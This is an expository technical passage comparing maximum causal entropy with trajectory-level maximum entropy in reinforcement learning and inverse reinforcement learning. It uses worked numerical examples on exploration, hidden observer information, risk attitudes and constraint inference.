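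Researchers have distinguished the two entropies most clearly in constraint inference, where the reward is known and the task is to infer what a person isn't allowed to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists two methods based on maximum entropy, both for deterministic environments, and two based on maximum causal entropy, both for stochastic ones.

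The choice of model matters here because an optimistic one can make a cautious driver look like one who is forbidden to use a road. Suppose the valley road again has a reward of 0 on a dry day and −50 in a flood, the hill road has a reward of −2, and a driver takes the hill road on 20 days in a row. Under the causal rule, a driver who is free to use both roads takes the valley road on 4.7 per cent of days, so this record has a probability of 38 per cent and doesn't suggest that the valley road is closed. The dynamics-weighted rule predicts the valley road on 87 per cent of days, which gives the record a probability of about 2 in a billion billion. Anyone who relied on that rule would conclude that the driver isn't allowed to use the valley road.

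Introductory teaching doesn't always distinguish maximum causal entropy from trajectory-level maximum entropy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* extends the trajectory-level formula to stochastic environments, and readers who first use the formula on a deterministic road map may not notice the problem until they apply it where outcomes are random.

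## What causal conditioning does not remove

An agent that maximises causal entropy gets no bonus for random outcomes, but it still gets one for choosing its own actions randomly. This bonus can be larger in states where more actions are available, so the agent prefers those states even when the dynamics are deterministic.

### A preference for many options

If a state has n actions of equal value, its soft value is that value plus α log n, where α is the temperature. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor and a hall, then stay in the one it picks. Each step in the corridor offers one action, with a reward of 1. Each step in the hall offers ten actions, all with a reward of 0. At temperature 1, a step in the hall is worth log 10 = 2.303 and a step in the corridor is worth 1. If the agent will stay for one step, it picks the hall 79 per cent of the time. If it will stay for five,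 it picks the hall 99.9 per cent of the time and gives up five units of reward for a choice between actions that all do the same thing. It prefers the corridor only when the temperature is below 0.43.

The number of steps matters in the same way. A robot that receives a reward of −1 per step and always has four equivalent moves gains log 4 − 1 = 0.386 from every extra step, so the objective favors never finishing the task.

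The usual remedy is to penalise the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy π₀ instead of rewarding entropy. The soft value then becomes

V(s) = α log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

which is an average over actions where the old formula had a sum. If π₀ is uniform, the change subtracts α log n. A step in the hall is then worth 0, and an agent with five steps to spend picks the hall 0.7 per cent of the time. The robot's extra steps cost 1 again. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) notes that a uniform reference policy reproduces the ordinary entropy bonus up to a constant. The constant matters here because it depends on the number of actions, which differs between the corridor and the hall.

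With a reference policy, the agent prefers states where a large share of the reference policy's actions are good. This doesn't help in the earlier example by Zhang and colleagues, where one state requires a precise action and the other is hopeless whatever the agent does. The agent has the same interval of actions in both states, so a uniform reference lowers both soft values by log 2, to −1.30 for the state requiring precision and −1.00 for the hopeless one, and the agent still chooses the hopeless state. Someone would have to supply a reference policy that already favoured precise actions to reverse the order.

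Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to any decision process with continuous actions can create such a trap, making the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen state arbitrarily bad without changing the policy that earns the most reward. In their simulations, soft actor-critic learned to fly a quadrotor with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic ones, where PPO succeeded. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped in some of the tasks that require precision, but not enough to outperform PPO.

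Duplicate actions cause a related problem. If two of three actions lead to the same state, an agent that picks uniformly goes there two-thirds of the time. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, which in this case means going there half the time. They split this entropy into two parts:

H(next state) = H(next state | action) + I(action; next state)

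The first part is the randomness of the environment, which makes an agent with a joint-entropy bonus seek noise. Baram and colleagues drop this part when the aim is control and keep the second. Summed over time, the second part is the directed information from actions to states, H(A||S) − H(A|S). Their method therefore subtracts from causal entropy the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the states are known, so duplicate actions no longer count.

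*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people count options in this way by asking participants to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group had one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right. From the first group's choices, the exponential model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, but 41 per cent did. The paper's own model gives similar paths less weight and predicts 47.5 per cent. The second group had only 37 participants, so the result is enough to reject the first prediction but not to confirm the second. The grid was deterministic, so trajectory-level and causal entropy make the same poor prediction.

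### When the dynamics are wrong or unknown

The causal backup averages over whatever transition probabilities we give it. If a faulty model puts the chance of winning the gamble at 70 per cent, the risky action gets a value of 2, and the agent takes it 73 per cent of the time. The agent's true expected return is then −2.66.

Errors of this kind don't cancel out, because an agent acts on the ones that make an action look good. Suppose it can choose among 100 copies of the gamble and has tried each three times. About three copies will have won at least twice. If the agent uses these frequencies as probabilities, it will value each of those three at 1.67 or more, above the value of the safe action, though each is really worth −4.

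An agent could instead track its own uncertainty. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that control as inference, as Levine presents it, leaves this uncertainty out. Their example has N actions, one choice per episode and no random outcomes. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The other actions give slightly less than 1. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start.

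| Method | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with N |

If there are enough episodes, the best plan is to try action 2 in the first one. This loses nothing if the action's reward is +2 and loses 3 if it is −2, for an average loss of 1.5. Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs before each episode and acts optimally for that world. It also loses 3 if the reward is −2, but it loses an average of 1 if the reward is +2, because it may not draw the correct world at first. Its average loss is therefore 2.

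Soft Q-learning replaces the unknown reward with its average, 0, so action 2 looks worse than every other action. With 100 actions, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes at a temperature of 1, and about once in two million at a temperature of 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that even at the best temperature, regret grows in proportion to N.

K-learning instead gives action 2 the value

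α log(½ exp(2/α) + ½ exp(−2/α))

This value is 1.33 at temperature 1 and 1.93 at temperature 0.1. At the lower temperature, an agent with 100 actions would choose action 2 in 99 per cent of episodes until it learned the action's reward. K-learning uses the same formula as the dynamics-weighted backup, but averages over the agent's beliefs about the world instead of over chance outcomes. After a single try, the agent knows action 2's reward, so both terms contain the same number and the optimism disappears. For larger problems, O'Donoghue and colleagues approximate this with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in a state.

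O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested longer problems, in which the only large reward is in the far corner of a grid and the agent must move right at every step to reach it. K-learning and Thompson sampling still learned quickly as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning didn't, whether it used a table of values or a neural network. They accept that algorithms based on control as inference can work extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty.

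### Optimism about ignorance and about chance

A second machine pays the same amounts as our gamble but either always wins or always loses. The agent doesn't know which, and gives "always wins" a 10 per cent probability. For a single play, both machines have an expected reward of −4.

Over 100 plays, the two machines are very different. On the first, each gamble loses an average of 5 compared with playing safe. On the second, the agent can gamble once and continue only if it wins. This gives it a 10 per cent chance of gaining 4 on each of 100 plays and a 90 per cent chance of losing 6 once, for an average gain of 34.6.

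If we give each backup only the 10 per cent, it assigns the same gambling probability to both machines. The causal agent gambles with probability 0.0067, so it takes about 149 episodes on average to first try the second machine. The dynamics-weighted agent gambles with probability 0.845. This is useful on the second machine, because an agent that updates its beliefs will stop after one loss. On the first machine, the agent already knows the odds, so losing gives it no reason to stop.

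Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, separate the two kinds of optimism by changing the event the agent conditions on. Levine calls a step optimal with a probability that depends on its reward, so a win is evidence for having gambled. Tarbouriech and colleagues call a state and action optimal if the best policy for the true world would reach them. If the agent knows the odds of our gamble, it also knows that the best policy is to play safe, so the probability that gambling is optimal is 0, not 0.845. They prove that, when the dynamics are known and only the rewards are uncertain, these probabilities match those of some policy acting under the true dynamics, and so don't assume good luck.

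Their example is a chain of L states with an unknown reward of +1 or −1 at the end, each equally likely. At every state the agent can leave for nothing or move right at a tiny cost. Both options look about equally good on average, so soft Q-learning tosses a fair coin at each state. With 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes to reach the end. (This assumes that the agent still has two actions at every step after leaving. If it had only one, the preference for many options would pull it to the right, and at temperature 1 it would reach the end in about one episode in 20.)

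Conditioning on the new event fixes this. If moving right was optimal in the first state, the reward must be +1, so moving right is optimal in all later states too. Like Thompson sampling, the agent tosses one coin at the start and reaches the end after an average of two episodes.

Computing these probabilities exactly is usually too hard, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with VAPOR. It gives each state and action a bonus that grows with the agent's uncertainty about the reward there and is zero where nothing is uncertain. They report that VAPOR reached the end of the chain in the first episode, and that a version with neural networks performed better on the grid task and on Atari games.

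### Information missing from the record

Causal conditioning uses what the agent knew when it acted, but an observer may have different information. The mechanic in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues can't see which part has failed, while a researcher with access to the simulator can. Suppose the battery and the starter are equally likely to have failed, a test costs 10, and replacing either part costs 100. A mechanic who guesses pays 150 on average, and one who tests first pays 110. But if we condition on the true fault, the test seems to waste 10, and we might infer that the mechanic enjoys testing or profits from it.

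Ziebart and colleagues therefore maximise H(A||O), the causal entropy with the mechanic's observations O in place of the states. A network of probabilities describes how faults in some parts cause failures in others. They use it to calculate the probability of each test result given all earlier results and repairs, and the expected cost, profit and time of each action. These probabilities and expected values replace the dynamics and rewards, and the backward recursion works as before. The policy now depends on the whole history of observations and actions, because an old test result is still evidence about the hidden fault. The model assumes that the mechanic never forgets a result.

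All of this requires a record of what the mechanic saw. Suppose instead that a driver hears a perfect flood forecast every morning, but the record contains only the road taken and the day's weather. A flood again costs 50 and the hill road 2. The driver follows the causal rule at temperature 1 and so takes the valley road on 88 per cent of dry days and practically never on flood days, which comes to 79 per cent of all days.

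If we leave the forecast out of the model, the driver seems to take the valley road without knowing the weather. A causal model with the right costs but no forecast predicts that the driver takes the valley road only 4.7 per cent of the time, as before. Fitting the cost of a flood to the record instead gives 6.6, because only a fairly harmless flood would explain so many trips through the valley. An agent that planned with this cost but had no forecast would often drive into floods that really cost 50.

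The dynamics-weighted model seems to do much better. It predicts 87 per cent, close to the driver's 79 per cent, and it also predicts almost no floods on those days. Someone comparing the two models could easily mistake the well-informed driver for an optimist.

The mistake can be detected from the weather record. If the driver had no information, one valley day in ten should bring a flood, and the chance of 79 valley days without one would be 0.02 per cent. In Pearl's terms, the coming weather is a hidden common cause of the driver's choice and the state of the road, and the link between causal conditioning and intervention assumes there is no such cause. Matching features is also no longer equivalent to maximising likelihood, because that equivalence requires the recorded transitions to follow the supplied dynamics. Matching the raw averages is impossible here, because an uninformed driver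 who used the valley this often would sometimes meet a flood.

If we know that forecasts exist and how accurate they are, we can treat the missing forecast as a hidden variable and average the likelihood over its possible values. Without that knowledge, different combinations of costs and private information can produce the same record.

### Demonstrators who like risk

Some people gamble more than the causal rule predicts, even without better information. They may like risk or overestimate their chances. In either case, a model that is wrong for an ideal agent could still describe their behavior accurately.

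Suppose someone takes our gamble half the time, and we know that playing safe is worth 1 to them, winning 5 and losing −5. Ito and Kashima's family of objectives, whose parameter η sets the attitude to risk, reproduces this behaviour at η = −0.57. This value lies between the causal rule at 0 and the dynamics-weighted rule near −1, so neither rule describes the person well. Alternatively, the person may follow the causal rule but believe that the chance of winning is 60 per cent, which makes the average value of the gamble 1, the same as playing safe.

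Changing the loss from −5 to −20 would show which explanation is right. The risk-seeking person would still gamble 49 per cent of the time, because the exponential makes large losses almost irrelevant. The person with the mistaken belief would gamble only 0.2 per cent of the time. Causal entropy is the better model for the second person, with their own beliefs as the dynamics. We would still use the true odds to predict how often they win.

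This test works only if we know the payoffs. If we don't, we also have to vary the chance of winning, as in the inverse gamble. When the chance of winning is 20 per cent, the risk-seeking person with η = −0.57 would gamble 77 per cent of the time, while the causal model with a prize of 55 predicts nearly 100 per cent.

The experiments described so far don't show which model predicts people best when they know the odds. Ziebart and colleagues used simulated agents, and Bobu and colleagues' participants did tasks that involved no chance. Ito and Kashima developed their family for controllers and adapted soft actor-critic to it, but didn't fit it to human choices. The case for the causal model of people therefore rests on convenience and on its worst-case guarantee, which doesn't describe how people usually treat risk. The entropy bonus allows for the random mistakes that Gleave and Toyer describe,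 but not for systematic ones. If someone consistently overestimates their luck, fitting the model will attribute the resulting mistakes to their reward.

The dynamics-weighted model can also describe a record better because of how someone collected it. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take our gamble, and posts only the episodes that ended with a positive reward. All the gambles in the posts are wins, as the altered dynamics predict. A causal model fitted to the posts would need to account for this selection, because the absence of losses is not evidence about the gambler's odds or preferences.

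### Rare disasters

Averaging over outcomes makes the causal agent neutral to risk in its returns. It weights a disaster by its probability and adds no further penalty. That ruled out the earlier action, which had a 1 per cent chance of −1,000, but it does not rule out the same action if the disaster is only −50. The action then yields 2 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, for an average of 1.48. If the alternative is a certain reward of 1, the causal agent takes the risk 62 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 99 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1. Taking this risk 100 times gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

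Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reward measures. If it measures money and the owner can afford the losses, taking the risk is right. If a loss of 50 would bankrupt the owner, the model needs a state for bankruptcy, so that the expected loss includes what the owner could have earned later. Designers who want more caution than that have to change the objective. For example, with η = 0.1 in Ito and Kashima's family, the action is worth −8.3, so the agent almost never takes it.

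Entropy adds a small risk of its own, because the agent gives every action some probability. At temperature 1, an agent choosing between two actions takes one that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000 choices. Over 10,000 such choices, the chance of taking the worse action at least once is 36 per cent.

Assuming risk neutrality also distorts what we infer about cautious people. Suppose a flood costs a driver 5, the hill road costs 2 as before, and the driver is risk-averse, with η = 1. The driver takes the valley road on 32 per cent of days. A causal model can fit this behaviour only by raising the cost of a flood to 27.6. The fitted model then matches the driver's behaviour exactly, as long as the valley floods on one day in ten. If it began to flood on half of all days, the driver would still take the valley road on 9 per cent of days, but the fitted model predicts less than one day in 100,000.
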